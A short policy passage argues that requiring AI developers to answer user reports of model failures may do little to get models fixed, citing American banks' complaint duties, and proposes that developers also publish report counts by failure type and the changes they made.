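A duty to answer reports would give affected people more reason to send them, but it might do less to get models fixed. American banks already have to answer each complaint, and this has had no known effect on enforcement. A developer could meet such a duty with form letters. It would have more reason to fix its model if it also had to publish how many reports it received about each kind of failure and what it changed in response.
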